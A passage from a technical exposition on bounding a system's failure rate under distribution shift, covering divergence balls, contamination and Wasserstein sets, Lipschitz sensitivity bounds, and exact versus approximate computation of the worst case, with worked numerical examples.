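With a cap of 2, the worst case is the worst half of the test distribution. If age and scanning may both shift, this half contains every older patient and no younger ones, and its failure rate is 1.6%. This case is unrealistic if the hospital's managers expect the same patients as before. Subbaswamy and colleagues found something similar with a real diagnostic model. When they let the patients' features shift, the worst 60% of cases had a very different age distribution from the full data, but when only test ordering could shift, the age distribution did not change.

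If age is fixed, the same cap allows the share of patients without a scan to double from 20% to 40% in each age group. The failure rate becomes 2.2% for older patients and 0.5% for younger ones, which averages 1.35%. Restricting what can shift matters more as the cap grows. If everything can shift, the worst-case failure rate reaches 100% at a cap of 100. If only age and scanning can shift, it never exceeds 4%, the highest rate in any group.

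These lower figures depend on the failure rate within each group staying the same. Duchi and colleagues warn that this assumption may be too optimistic when something unmeasured affects the outcome. In predicting whether people will reoffend, for example, the link between the type of crime and the outcome may differ between racial groups because of income or location. The diagnostic tool could have the same problem if clinicians in the original hospital skipped the scan for patients who looked well, while a new hospital skips it whenever the scanner is busy. Older patients without a scan would then be sicker in the new hospital than in the original one, and the tool might fail on more than 4% of them. Adding the patient's apparent condition to the fixed variables would help only if somebody recorded it.

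With four large groups, the developer can count the failures in each. But if W is continuous or consists of text, hardly any two cases share a value, so the developer can't observe the average loss at each value. Li et al. and Subbaswamy et al. both fit a second model to predict this average, then correct the final estimate for that model's errors.

### Divergence balls

A cap limits the largest weight that any case can have. A divergence ball instead limits an average amount of change, and contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius r. The three most common divergences are

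chi-square: E[(L − 1)²]

Kullback–Leibler (KL): E[L log L]

total variation: ½ E[|L − 1|].

Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. The definition of chi-square above follows Kuhn and colleagues. Zhou and Liu divide it by two, so a radius of 0.2 here is a radius of 0.1 in their paper.

The chi-square and KL divergences are infinite if Q includes cases that are impossible under P, so their balls contain only reweightings of P. Total variation stays finite, and its ball also contains distributions with entirely new cases unless the developer excludes them. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature excludes them.

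For a failure rate, the search for the worst distribution is short. Take any Q in the ball and replace the weights of all failures by their average, and likewise for the successes. The failure rate q stays the same. None of the three divergences can rise, because each is the average of a convex function of L, and averaging the inputs of a convex function never increases its mean. It is therefore enough to consider distributions that give every failure the weight q/p and every success the weight (1 − q)/(1 − p). Substituting these into the definitions gives three conditions on q:

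chi-square: (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ r

KL: q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r

total variation: |q − p| ≤ r.

The worst rate is p + √(r p(1 − p)) for chi-square and p + r for total variation, each capped at 100%. The chi-square formula is a special case of a result by Kuhn and colleagues, who prove that for any bounded loss, the squared change in its mean is at most r times its variance under P. The KL condition has no such simple solution, but it can be rewritten in a form that also covers other kinds of loss.

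### Deriving the KL bound

Giguere obtains this form from a formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983. The formula itself takes only a few lines to prove. Choose any number c > 0 and construct a distribution G from P by multiplying the probability of every failure by e^c and then rescaling so that the total is 1. The density ratio of G to P is

e^(cH) / M, where M = E[e^(cH)] = 1 − p + p e^c.

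Now compare Q with G instead of P. The KL divergence of Q from G is

E[L log L] − c E[L × H] + log M = KL(Q, P) − cq + log M.

A KL divergence is never negative, so

cq ≤ KL(Q, P) + log M.

The two sides are equal when Q is G itself. This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula for the case of a failure rate: log M is the largest value that cq − KL(Q, P) can take over all reweightings Q. If the divergence is at most r, dividing by c gives

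q ≤ ( r + log(1 − p + p e^c) ) / c.

The inequality holds for every positive c, so the developer can use the c that makes the right-hand side smallest. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) gives the same expression for the probability of a rare event. No better bound is possible with this information, because at the best c, G lies on the edge of the ball and its failure rate equals the bound. This argument requires a radius below log(1/p). At log(1/p) or above, the ball is large enough for Q to consist entirely of failures.

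For p = 1% and r = log 1.2 ≈ 0.182, the best c is about 2.56. Then e^c is about 12.9 and log M is about 0.112, so the bound is (0.182 + 0.112) / 2.56, or about 11.5%. The condition on q in the previous subsection gives the same figure. The same formula bounds an average loss instead of a failure rate if H is the loss and M is the average of e^(cH) over P.

Because p must be estimated from a sample, Giguere considers every distribution of outcomes whose mean is at most the upper confidence bound and takes the largest result. For a failure rate, this is the same as replacing p with the upper confidence bound, because the worst rate never falls as p rises. The same substitution works for the cap and the other two balls. The first assistant from the earlier example had a t bound of 0.59% on the test distribution. If no event becomes more than 1.2 times as likely, its worst-case bound is 0.71%,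 within the 1.5% tolerance. Over a KL ball with radius log 1.2, the bound is about 9.6%, so the assistant fails.

### What a cap loses when it becomes a ball

The radius log 1.2 comes from a cap of 1.2 on L. Giguere proves that a cap of γ implies a KL divergence of at most log γ, since log L is at most log γ for every case and so is its average over Q. His experiments start from the cap, which people can understand, and convert it to a KL bound that his algorithm can use.

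A cap also limits the other two divergences. The chi-square divergence equals E[L²] − 1, which is at most γE[L] − 1 = γ − 1. For total variation, Q and P have at least 1/γ of their probability in common, so the distance is at most 1 − 1/γ. With a cap of 1.2, the radii are 0.2 for chi-square, 0.182 for KL and 1/6 for total variation. None of these radii can be smaller in general, because a distribution that drops one sixth of P's probability and multiplies the rest by 1.2 satisfies the cap and lies at exactly these three distances.

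The worst failure rates are nevertheless very different.

| Set | Radius | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1.2 | – | 12.0% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Chi-square ball | 0.2 | 23.4% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| KL ball | log 1.2 ≈ 0.182 | 32.0% | 11.5% | 5.9% |
| Total variation ball | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 26.7% | 17.7% | 16.8% |

For p = 1%, the chi-square bound is 0.01 + √(0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.054, and the total variation bound is 0.01 + 0.167 = 0.177. All four bounds in the table follow from the assumption that no event becomes more than 1.2 times as likely, but only the first is tight under that assumption.

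The loss occurs because a ball limits the total amount of change but not where it happens. The radius has to be large enough to include a distribution that drops a sixth of P and raises the weight of the rest by a fifth. A ball that large also contains distributions that use the whole radius to make failures more common. If failures are rare, multiplying their probability by a large factor adds little to the chi-square divergence, because few cases change much. When failures start at 1%, they can become 5.45 times as common within the chi-square ball. This contributes 0.01 × (5.45 − 1)² ≈ 0.198 to the divergence, almost the entire radius of 0.2. Total variation measures only how much probability has moved, so moving 16.7 percentage points from successes to failures gives the same distance whether failures began at 10% or at 0.1%.

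The problem gets worse as systems get safer. When p falls from 1% to 0.1%, the worst rate falls tenfold under the cap, by a factor of 3.6 under the chi-square ball, and by about half under the KL ball. Under a fixed total variation ball it barely changes, so a developer gets almost no credit for making a fairly safe system ten times safer. The order of the balls can also change with p. At p = 10%, the KL ball gives a higher worst rate than the total variation ball.

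Birrell and colleagues explain the weakness of KL for rare events in terms of the density ratio. A KL limit controls only the average of log L, whereas the probability of a rare event depends on how large L can become on a small part of the distribution. To control this, they use the Rényi divergences, a family based on E[L^k] for different orders k. KL is the limit as k approaches 1, the order k = 2 corresponds to chi-square, and the logarithm of the cap appears as k goes to infinity. For any k above 1, their bound for a rare event can be written as

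q ≤ (E[L^k])^(1/k) × p^(1 − 1/k).

Zhou and Liu derive an inequality with the same exponent. When k = 2, the bound is proportional to the square root of p, so a hundredfold reduction in p lowers it only tenfold. As k increases, the bound becomes closer to proportional to p. If L is capped at γ, E[L^k] is at most γ^(k − 1), and the bound becomes (γp)^(1 − 1/k). For the 1% failure rate and the cap of 1.2, this is 11.0% at k = 2, 1.9% at k = 10 and 1.25% at k = 100. The inequality is not exact, since the direct chi-square calculation gave 5.4%, compared with 11.0% here for k = 2. But limits on higher powers of L recover the tightness lost in the conversion.

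For a plain failure rate, a developer who believes the density ratio L has a cap should multiply the rate by that cap and skip the conversion. But Birrell and colleagues consider a cap untenable in many cases, and illustrate this with a model of battery lifetimes fitted to 124 lithium-ion batteries. The data contain very few early failures, so nobody knows how quickly the probability of failure falls as the lifetime approaches zero. If it falls more slowly than the model predicts, L grows without limit at the shortest lifetimes, so no finite cap holds. Birrell and colleagues instead let the user specify how often L may exceed each level. One of their options is a power law, which permits arbitrarily large density ratios but makes them increasingly rare.

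## What if deployment brings cases that were never tested?

Reweighting cannot account for cases that had zero probability in testing. Suppose that none of the assistant's test requests included a photograph, and that a share z of future requests will. If the assistant fails on a fraction f of these, its overall failure rate is

(1 − z)p + zf,

where p is the failure rate on requests like those in the test. However much data the developer collects from the test distribution, f could still be anything up to 100%. A useful bound therefore needs an extra assumption. Contamination sets assume that new cases are rare, which limits z. Wasserstein balls assume that new cases are close to tested ones, and need to know how quickly the system gets worse with distance.

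### Assuming that new cases are rare

Peter Huber introduced the contamination model into robust statistics in 1964. In a contamination set, the deployment distribution is

Q = (1 − e)P + eN,

where e is a small fraction and N can be any distribution at all. At worst, every case from N is a failure, so the worst failure rate is (1 − e)p + e. With the assistant's observed rate of 0.48% and e = 1%, this is about 1.48%, just within the tolerance of 1.5%. Replacing the observed rate with its t bound of 0.59% gives 1.58%, and the assistant fails. It would pass only if e were at most about 0.9%.

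This calculation requires no knowledge of the new cases because it counts every one of them as a failure. Even a system that never fails on the test distribution therefore has a worst-case failure rate of e.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) explains that a density-ratio cap lets deployment drop some of the tested cases, whereas contamination lets it add new ones. A total variation ball of radius e allows both, so its worst rate is slightly higher than under contamination, at p + e. A KL ball can also allow new cases if it measures the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging log(P/Q) over P. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna, 2024) shows that with radius r, a share 1 − exp(−r) of the cases can then be anything, which is one sixth for the radius log 1.2.

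Developers can combine contamination with other sets. If up to 30% of the assistant's requests may be unusual and a further 1% may be entirely new, the worst rate is 0.99 × 1.04% + 1%, or about 2.03%. Chen and colleagues use this combination to train a text classifier. The group shares cover changes in known groups, and the contamination covers whatever the groups miss.

### Credal sets and upper expectations

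The theory of imprecise probability provides common terms for all these sets. It represents incomplete knowledge by a set of distributions, called a *credal set*, instead of a single distribution. Most authors require the set to be closed and convex. The *upper expectation* of a quantity is the supremum of its expected value over the set, and the *lower expectation* is the infimum, or greatest lower bound. For the assistant whose share of unusual requests is between 5% and 30%, the lower and upper expectations of failure are 0.34% and 1.04%.

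A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Adding mixtures to a set never raises its worst-case failure rate, because a mixture's failure rate lies between those of the distributions it combines. If a set consists of all mixtures of a few distributions, checking those few is therefore enough to find the worst case. For the assistant, those are the distributions with 5% and 30% unusual requests.

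Chen and colleagues emphasise that the upper expectation equals the worst-case risk in distributionally robust optimisation. In the older theory, the contamination fraction also means the probability that a source of information is unreliable. Here, it would be the probability that the test results do not apply to a given case. Kuhn and colleagues describe a parallel result from finance, in which any risk measure that satisfies the coherence axioms and a technical continuity condition equals the worst expected value over some set of distributions. The conditional value at risk is one such measure.

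Kuhn and colleagues also relate worst-case reasoning to the Ellsberg paradox of 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even though the unknown mix might be just as favourable. In credal terms, the probability of drawing red from the known urn is exactly 50%, while the probability for the unknown urn has a lower value of 0% and an upper value of 100%. Someone who judges a bet by its lower expectation will choose the known urn.

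### When the worst case is infinite

A failure counts as 1 at most, but a financial loss or a prediction error may have no upper limit. Under contamination, the worst average loss is

(1 − e) × average loss in testing + e × supremum of the loss.

If the loss is unbounded, the worst-case average loss is infinite whenever e, the share of deployment cases drawn from the untested distribution N, is above zero. Suppose e is 0.1% and N consists of a single kind of case with loss M. These cases add 0.001M to the average, which is €1,000 if M is €1 million and €1 million if M is €1 billion. Because M can be arbitrarily large, so can the average. Chan and colleagues show that one remedy is to assume that the true distribution belongs to a known family, such as the normal distributions, which often rules out distributions with an isolated spike far from the data.

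Chen and colleagues instead restrict where the new cases can fall. Their method learns a bounded region, the bulk, that contains most of the data distribution. One part of the data sets the region's shape, such as an ellipsoid around the average case. The other part sets its size, which is the smallest that contains at least a share 1 − γ of the distribution with confidence 1 − δ. With m cases in the second part, the method can certify a γ no smaller than √(ln(2/δ) / 2m). For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, this minimum is 4.3%. Common losses are bounded above within the bulk, so the worst average loss there is finite.

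Some deployment cases may still fall outside the bulk, and Chen and colleagues bound their contribution by assuming that large losses are not too common. If the root-mean-square loss in deployment is at most M, and a share s of cases falls outside the bulk, those cases add at most M√s to the average. With M = €2,000 and s = 4%, they add at most €400. Test data can't establish M or s, so the bound is only as reliable as the assumptions about both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fully evaluating the inequality requires deployment data, and that the training data do not reveal the contamination fraction.

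In their experiments, they used the finite worst case within the bulk as a training objective. They trained house-price models on the eastern half of California and tested them on the westernmost fifth. The average error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a method based on Wasserstein balls. The objective was evidently still useful for training when the adversary was restricted to the bulk, but the comparison doesn't show whether losses in the west stayed below a certified limit.

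### Assuming that new cases are close to tested ones

Cases that had zero probability in testing can still be very close to cases that were tested. Suppose a thermometer's readings were rounded to one decimal place in testing but arrive unrounded in deployment. Almost every reading then had probability zero in testing, so the KL divergence is infinite, although no reading has moved by more than 0.05 degrees. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, also object that KL can be infinite for two distributions that generate nearly identical samples. They instead use a distance based on how far the cases have moved.

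To define it, pair each test case X with a deployment case X′ so that the first members of the pairs follow P and the second members follow Q. There are many ways to do this. The *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance between partners under the best pairing:

W(P, Q) = min E[d(X, X′)], with the minimum taken over all pairings.

The user chooses d, the distance between individual cases. A *Wasserstein ball* contains every Q with W(P, Q) ≤ r.

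Let h(x) be the loss on case x. Its *Lipschitz constant* K is the smallest number such that

|h(x′) − h(x)| ≤ K × d(x, x′) for all cases x and x′.

Under the best pairing of P with any Q in the ball,

E[h(X′)] − E[h(X)] = E[h(X′) − h(X)] ≤ K × E[d(X, X′)] ≤ K × r.

The average loss in deployment is therefore at most the average loss in testing plus r × K.

Suppose a delivery drone lands an average of 40 cm from its target in tests, and each extra metre per second of wind changes the error by at most 10 cm. If the wind speeds in deployment are within a Wasserstein distance of 1.5 m/s of those in testing, and nothing else changes, the average error is at most 40 + 1.5 × 10 = 55 cm. The bound covers winds stronger than any tested, but only if the 10 cm limit also holds for them, which the test results cannot show.

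If the loss grows faster than the distance, no finite K exists and the worst case can again be infinite. For example, moving a share r/m of the cases by a distance m uses up the radius r exactly. With squared error, this adds about (r/m) × m² = rm to the average loss, which grows without limit as m increases. With absolute error, it adds only about r. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives the condition for linear predictors, using versions of the Wasserstein distance that average a power of each movement. For an error raised to the power a, the worst case is finite if the power in the distance is at least a, and infinite for every positive radius if it is lower.

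### Failures are jumps

When failure is yes-or-no, H has no finite Lipschitz constant either, because it jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbouring cases. The worst case is still finite, but finding it requires knowing how far each safe case is from failure. Suppose the drone fails whenever it misses its landing pad, and its test landings were as follows:

| Share of test landings | Extra wind needed for a miss |
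|---|---|
| 1% | None, already a miss |
| 2% | 0.5 m/s |
| 5% | 2 m/s |
| 92% | 5 m/s |

With a radius of 0.01 m/s, the worst distribution adds 0.5 m/s of wind to the 2% of landings nearest to failure. This uses the whole radius, since 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and raises the failure rate by two percentage points to 3%. No other distribution within the radius gives a higher failure rate, because every other safe landing needs at least four times as much extra wind to become a miss. Blanchet and Murthy prove that, in general, the worst distribution moves the safe cases nearest to failure until it has used up the radius. If several cases are equally near, it may move only some of them.

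The developer can also get a valid bound without finding the worst distribution. Let D(x) be the distance from case x to the nearest failure, with D(x) = 0 if x is already one. For any λ > 0, the failure rate of every Q in the ball is at most

λr + E[max(0, 1 − λD(X))].

To see why, take a pair (X, X′) in which X′ is a failure. Then d(X, X′) is at least D(X), so λd(X, X′) + max(0, 1 − λD(X)) is at least 1. Averaging over all pairs gives the result. For the drone with r = 0.01 and λ = 2, the bound is 2% + 1% = 3%, which matches the direct calculation.

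The second term is the mean of a number between 0 and 1 over the test distribution, so a developer who can compute D and chooses λ before seeing the data can apply an ordinary confidence bound to it. The alternative is to centre the ball on the sample and make it large enough to contain the true distribution, but in high dimensions more data hardly shrinks the required radius. Chu notes that the radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n) for N samples in n dimensions. With a billion samples and the 12,288 dimensions of the language model GPT-3, N^(−1/n) is still 0.998.

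A limit on average movement can be very pessimistic. If every landing had 0.5 m/s more wind, the drone would miss 3% of the time. The ball that contains this uniform change has a radius of 0.5, and its worst miss rate is 15.8%. The worst distribution reaches that rate by making large changes to a few landings instead of a small change to every landing. Turning the nearest 7% of landings into misses uses only 0.11 of the radius, and the remaining 0.39 is enough to turn another 7.8%. A developer who expects a uniform change can instead limit how far any single case moves. With a limit of 0.5 m/s per landing, the worst miss rate is 3%.

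### Sensitivity bounds for neural networks

K and D describe how a system behaves on inputs that nobody has tested, so the developer has to get them from the system itself. For a neural network, software can bound the sensitivity of the output using the network's weights. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, propose joining such a bound to a Wasserstein radius:

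average loss in deployment ≤ average loss in testing + r × A × B.

A is a limit on how fast the loss changes with the network's output, and B is a verified limit on how fast the output changes with the input. This assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of correct answers for each input stays the same.

The proof has a gap, because it compares the losses at two inputs as if both had the same correct answer. For example, a network might output 0 for every input when the correct answer is 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for all others. Its output never changes, so B is zero, and the inequality implies that no covariate shift can increase the loss. Yet if all inputs move from 0.49 to 0.51, the average absolute error rises from 0 to 1. The inequality holds if each case keeps its correct answer when its input changes, as in Gokavarapu and colleagues' worked example. This assumption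 is reasonable for sensor noise, since a slightly blurred photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but less so when the inputs change because the world has changed.

Chu's framework makes this assumption explicit by including the correct answer in the distance between cases. Changing an answer by one unit adds κ to the distance. If κ is infinite, answers cannot change as cases move. If κ is finite, the bound for absolute error becomes the average error plus r times the larger of B and 1/κ. The 1/κ term covers the network that always outputs 0.

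Even a valid sensitivity bound may be far too high. The simplest method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as typically too pessimistic. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they return the original inputs, so their true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Ten such pairs would give a product of more than a million. Exact verification avoids this overestimate, but for common networks the problem is NP-complete, and exact methods can take exponentially long in the worst case.

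Developers can instead design the network to keep the bound small. Brau and colleagues review designs in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product of the constants is also at most 1. Chu leaves the network unchanged and replaces the straight line r × K with a curve that flattens where the network's response does. He tested this on a small network that predicted travel times to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 locations. The curve gave a much tighter bound than the Lipschitz constant. An estimate from the network's average gradient could fall below the true worst case, so it could not replace the bound.

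For a classifier, a sensitivity bound also limits D, the distance to failure. The network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. If L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the scores, no movement shorter than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

can change the prediction, with distances measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. For a correct prediction whose right answer stays the same, D is at least this large. Using a value below the true D can only raise the bound on the failure rate, so the bound remains valid. But the looseness matters. With a score gap of 2, the guaranteed distance is 1.41 if L = 1 and 0.35 if L = 4. If every correct case had this gap, a radius of 0.1 would add at most about 7 percentage points to the failure rate with L = 1, and about 28 with L = 4.

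### Does distance track danger?

All these bounds depend on the choice of d. Wind speed is a natural choice for the drone, because stronger wind makes landing harder. Distance between images is harder to interpret. Brightening a whole photograph changes every pixel but may not affect a classifier, while a change too small to see can reverse its prediction. Brau and colleagues note that such adversarial changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. A Wasserstein ball does not distinguish likely changes from those only an attacker would make, so its worst case may be realistic for a system under attack but much too pessimistic for one that faces ordinary noise.

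With text, the opposite mismatch can occur. Adding the word "not" to a medical instruction is a tiny edit, but it can make the originally correct answer dangerous. A distance measure based on meaning would treat that edit as a larger change, but it would also place a harmful query close to its paraphrases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that such paraphrases can differ greatly in their probability of producing a harmful answer. If the loss is that probability, K would have to be very large under this measure, so even a small radius could allow a large increase in harm.

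## How is the supremum computed, and what if the search misses it?

A worst-case bound holds only if the reported value is at least the supremum. A numerical search evaluates the bound at finitely many mixes and reports the highest value it finds, which can be below the supremum but never above it. Stopping the search early can therefore understate the worst case and let a system pass a test it should fail.

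The assistant's t bound rises to 1.32% when 30% of requests are unusual. If the tolerance were 1.2% and the search covered only mixes with up to 25% unusual requests, the highest value found would be 1.13%, and the assistant would pass. The guarantee relies on B(q*), the bound at the true mix, being at most the supremum, but B(q*) may well exceed the highest value found by the search.

Giguere and colleagues acknowledge that Shifty's optimiser only approximates the supremum. For many uncertainty sets, a developer can instead compute the exact value or an upper bound on it.

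### Simplicial homology optimisation

Shifty uses the algorithm from *A simplicial homology algorithm for Lipschitz optimisation* (Endres, Sandrock and Focke, 2018). It is designed for functions that a computer can evaluate but not easily analyse. The algorithm looks for a minimum, so Shifty searches for the highest bound by minimising −B(q). It has four steps.

1. Evaluate the function at points spread over the allowed region.
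2. Join neighbouring points into triangles, or into their equivalents in higher dimensions, called simplices. Give each edge a direction, from the lower value to the higher.
3. Select every point whose edges all lead upwards. Each one marks the approximate bottom of a valley.
4. Start an ordinary local optimiser from each selected point, and return the lowest value that any of them reaches.

Endres and colleagues demonstrate this on a function of two variables with three local minima. The algorithm selected three starting points with 15 sampled points and again selected three with 150, each closer to a true minimum. The older method they wanted to improve often started several descents in the same valley, which wasted effort.

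For smooth functions, Endres and colleagues prove that the simplices around each selected point contain at least one stationary point, where the function is flat, or a minimum on the region's boundary. They also prove that once there is exactly one true stationary point around each selected point, sampling more points never increases the number of valleys found. As they acknowledge, nobody can check this condition for a function known only through its values. The search can miss a narrow valley that lies between the sampled points. One of their stopping rules ends the search when the number of valleys found stops growing, which is sensible but doesn't prove that the search has found them all.

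Hoeffding's version of the bound has kinks, because the group with the largest weight changes from mix to mix. *Invariance and convergence of partitioning based optimisation algorithms*, a later paper by Endres, Sandrock and Focke, covers functions with kinks and jumps. It proves that if the algorithm uses its own simplicial sampling, the search converges to the true optimum as the number of points tends to infinity, because repeated subdivision eventually puts a sampled point as close as desired to every allowed point. The proof doesn't bound how far the result could be from the optimum after a given number of evaluations.

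SciPy's *shgo* function, a widely available implementation, uses 100 points and one iteration by default. In the developers' guide to shgo, a run with 30 initial points on a test function with many valleys found 13 local minima, and a longer run found 39. The lowest was already among the 13, but there was no way to know this from the first run alone. The guide also warns that shgo is unlikely to solve problems with more than ten variables quickly unless the user supplies extra information.

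Some problems have a structure that makes a general search unnecessary. On the benchmark problem horst-1, Endres and colleagues' algorithm needed 97 evaluations with simplicial sampling, while Lc-DISIMPL needed 7. Lc-DISIMPL starts by evaluating the corners of the allowed region, and the solutions to several of the benchmark problems were at corners. The worst mix for Shifty's bounds can always be found at a corner.

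### Why checking the corners is enough

The argument for this is not part of Shifty, so a developer should check each step before relying on it. It depends on convexity. A function B is convex if, for any two mixes a and b and any λ between 0 and 1,

B(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λB(a) + (1 − λ)B(b).

The t bound, m(q) + t × s(q) / √n, is convex in the deployment shares q at any confidence level above 50%. Each weighted outcome is a test result multiplied by q(t) / p(t), so the list of weighted outcomes and its mean m(q) are both linear in q. The standard deviation s(q) is proportional to the length of the list, viewed as a vector, after subtracting the mean from every entry. By the triangle inequality, the length of a mixture of two vectors is at most the same mixture of their lengths, so s(q) is convex. The multiplier t is positive at these confidence levels, so the bound adds a positive multiple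 of a convex function to a linear one, and the sum is convex.

In Hoeffding's version, the margin is a positive constant times r(q), which for a failure rate is the largest of the weights q(t) / p(t). Each weight is linear in q, and the largest of several linear functions is convex, so the margin is convex in q even if it is not smooth. Giguere wrote that the supremum of this version has no closed form because the bound might not be smooth.

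If every group's share lies in an interval and the shares add up to 1, the allowed mixes form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Every allowed mix is a weighted average of the corners. Because the bound is convex, its value at that mix is at most the same weighted average of its values at the corners, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Computing the bound at every corner and taking the highest value therefore gives the exact supremum.

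Conditional safety quantities need one more step, because their weights are ratios of linear functions of q. By Bayes' rule, as before, group t's share of the cases where the conditioning event occurs is

w(t) = c(t)q(t) / D(q),

where c(t) is the event's probability in group t and D(q) is the sum of c(u)q(u) over all groups u. Both bounds are convex in w, by the same argument as before, but not necessarily in q. For a mix q = λa + (1 − λ)b, however, substitution gives

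w(q) = μ w(a) + (1 − μ) w(b), with μ = λD(a) / D(q).

So a mix between a and b still produces a w between w(a) and w(b), but a different fraction of the way from one to the other. In the earlier example, raising the overall share of unusual requests from 5% to 17.5% to 30% raises the share of medical requests that are unusual from 17% to 46% to 63%. The bound at a mix between a and b therefore never exceeds the higher of the bounds at a and b, and the worst mix is again at a corner, provided the event has positive probability at every corner.

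The argument does not extend to every combination of rates. Suppose a model approves every older applicant and no younger one, and men make up 10% of older applicants and 90% of younger ones. At the two corners, where all applicants are older or all are younger, men and women have equal approval rates. If half are older, the model approves 10% of men and 90% of women, a gap of 80 points. This doesn't affect Shifty's safety test, which bounds each rate separately. But Giguere and colleagues also use the optimiser in their experiments to find the mix at which a trained model is least fair. That mix may not be at a corner, and if the search missed it, the model would appear fairer than it is.

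### How many corners there are

At a corner, every share except one is at an end of its interval, and the remaining share is whatever makes the total 100%. With K groups, there are at most K × 2^(K−1) candidates, and the developer discards those where the remaining share falls outside its interval. The diagnostic tool's four patient groups give 32 candidates, but only 11 are distinct, allowed corners. If 10,000 test patients had produced exactly the failure rates in the earlier table, the highest t bound would be 1.62%.

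The number of candidate corners is 5,120 for ten groups, more than 10 million for twenty, and about 16 billion for thirty. With many groups, the developer can use an upper limit that takes far less computation. For a plain failure rate, s(q) is at most the square root of the average squared outcome (apart from a factor of √(n/(n − 1)), which is negligible here). That average is Σ q(t)² f(t) / p(t), where f(t) is group t's observed failure rate. When q(t) lies between a and b, q(t)² is at most (a + b)q(t) − ab, the straight line joining its values at a and b. Replacing each square with its line makes the sum linear, so the developer can maximize it by filling the groups in order of their coefficients, as in the earlier calculation of the worst mix. Adding the resulting margin to the largest weighted failure rate gives 1.625% for the diagnostic tool, compared with 1.623% from listing the corners.

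The sets in Shifty's experiments have very few corners. In the experiment with Brazilian university students, each of five races had a minimum share equal to 70% of its share in the data and a maximum 30 points higher. The minimums add up to 70%, so each corner gives the remaining 30 points to one race, which makes five corners, apart from rounding. The experiment with US census data had two groups and two corners. Evaluating the bound at every corner, five times in the first experiment and twice in the second, would have given the exact supremum.

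The highest bound is not always at the mix with the highest failure rate. The smallest race made up 0.2% of the students. Suppose a sample of 10,000 students shows a 10% failure rate in every race, so every mix also has a 10% rate. The t bound is 10.5% at the corner that favours the largest race but 13.5% at the corner that favours the smallest, because each of the 20 students from the smallest race counts about 150 times. The search therefore has to compare the bounds themselves, not just the failure rates.

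### Duality

A different approach replaces the search for the highest value with a calculation that always gives an upper bound. For the diagnostic tool, choose any number μ. Because the shares add up to 1, the failure rate equals

μ + Σ q(t) (f(t) − μ).

If we drop the requirement that the shares add up to 1, we can set each share to whichever end of its interval makes its term larger. Dropping a requirement can only raise the maximum, so the result is at least the worst failure rate, whatever μ is. With μ = 2%, it is 1.53%. With μ = 1%, it is 1.38%, exactly the worst rate found earlier.

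This is an example of *duality*, which turns a maximisation over distributions into a minimisation over a few auxiliary numbers, here only μ. Every allowed value of μ gives a valid bound, and minimising over μ gives the tightest of these. If the computer stops early, the bound is looser but still valid.

The KL bound derived earlier, (r + log(1 − p + p e^c)) / c, has the same form, with c in place of μ. For p = 1% and r = log 1.2, different choices of c give these bounds.

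| c | Bound on the deployment failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9% |
| 2 | 12.2% |
| 2.56 (best) | 11.5% |
| 3 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 21.8% |

An ordinary search is still useful alongside the dual calculation. A distribution with a 10% failure rate has a KL divergence of about 0.144 from the test distribution, which is inside the radius of 0.182. The worst rate is therefore at least 10%, and the dual calculation with c = 3 gives an upper bound of 11.9%. If the tolerance is outside this range, the developer can stop, because the test result is already certain.

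For some problems, the best dual value stays above the supremum. The bound is then looser than it could be but still valid. For the KL ball, the best dual value equals the supremum.

### The alternating algorithm

The table treats p as known. When it has to be estimated, the candidates are, as before, all distributions of outcomes whose mean is at most the upper confidence bound. If outcome v has probability p(v), the KL bound for a given p and c is

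F(p, c) = (r + log Σ p(v) e^(cv)) / c.

Giguere's version of this formula includes extra terms for the mean, which cancel. His algorithm holds c fixed and finds the candidate distribution p with the largest F, then holds p fixed and finds the c with the smallest F. It repeats these two steps until p and c stop changing, and returns the value after a minimising step.

Whether that value is safe depends on when the algorithm stops. Suppose the true test distribution, p*, is among the candidates. For every c, F(p*, c) is a valid bound on the mean outcome in deployment. Right after an exact maximising step, F(p, c) is at least F(p*, c), so it is also a valid bound. After a minimising step, c has changed but p has not, so F(p, c) may be less than F(p*, c) and may not be a valid bound.

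An invented example shows how large the difference can be. In the first candidate distribution, 20% of cases cost €1,000, and in the second, 2% cost €5,000. All other cases cost nothing. The candidates are these two distributions and their mixtures, and the radius is again log 1.2. Starting from c = 0.05, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

| Step | c | Distribution | F(p, c) | Valid for every candidate? |
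|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise over p | 0.05 | First | €3,850 | Yes |
| Minimise over c | 1.26 | First | €469 | No |
| Maximise over p | 1.26 | Second | €2,110 | Yes |
| Minimise over c | 0.43 | Second | €752 | Yes, but not yet confirmed |
| Maximise over p | 0.43 | Second | €752 | Yes |

(The values of c are for costs in thousands of euros.) The true worst case is €752, so a developer who stopped after the second step would report a figure more than a third too low. The developer can avoid this error by finishing with an exact maximising step and reporting its result.

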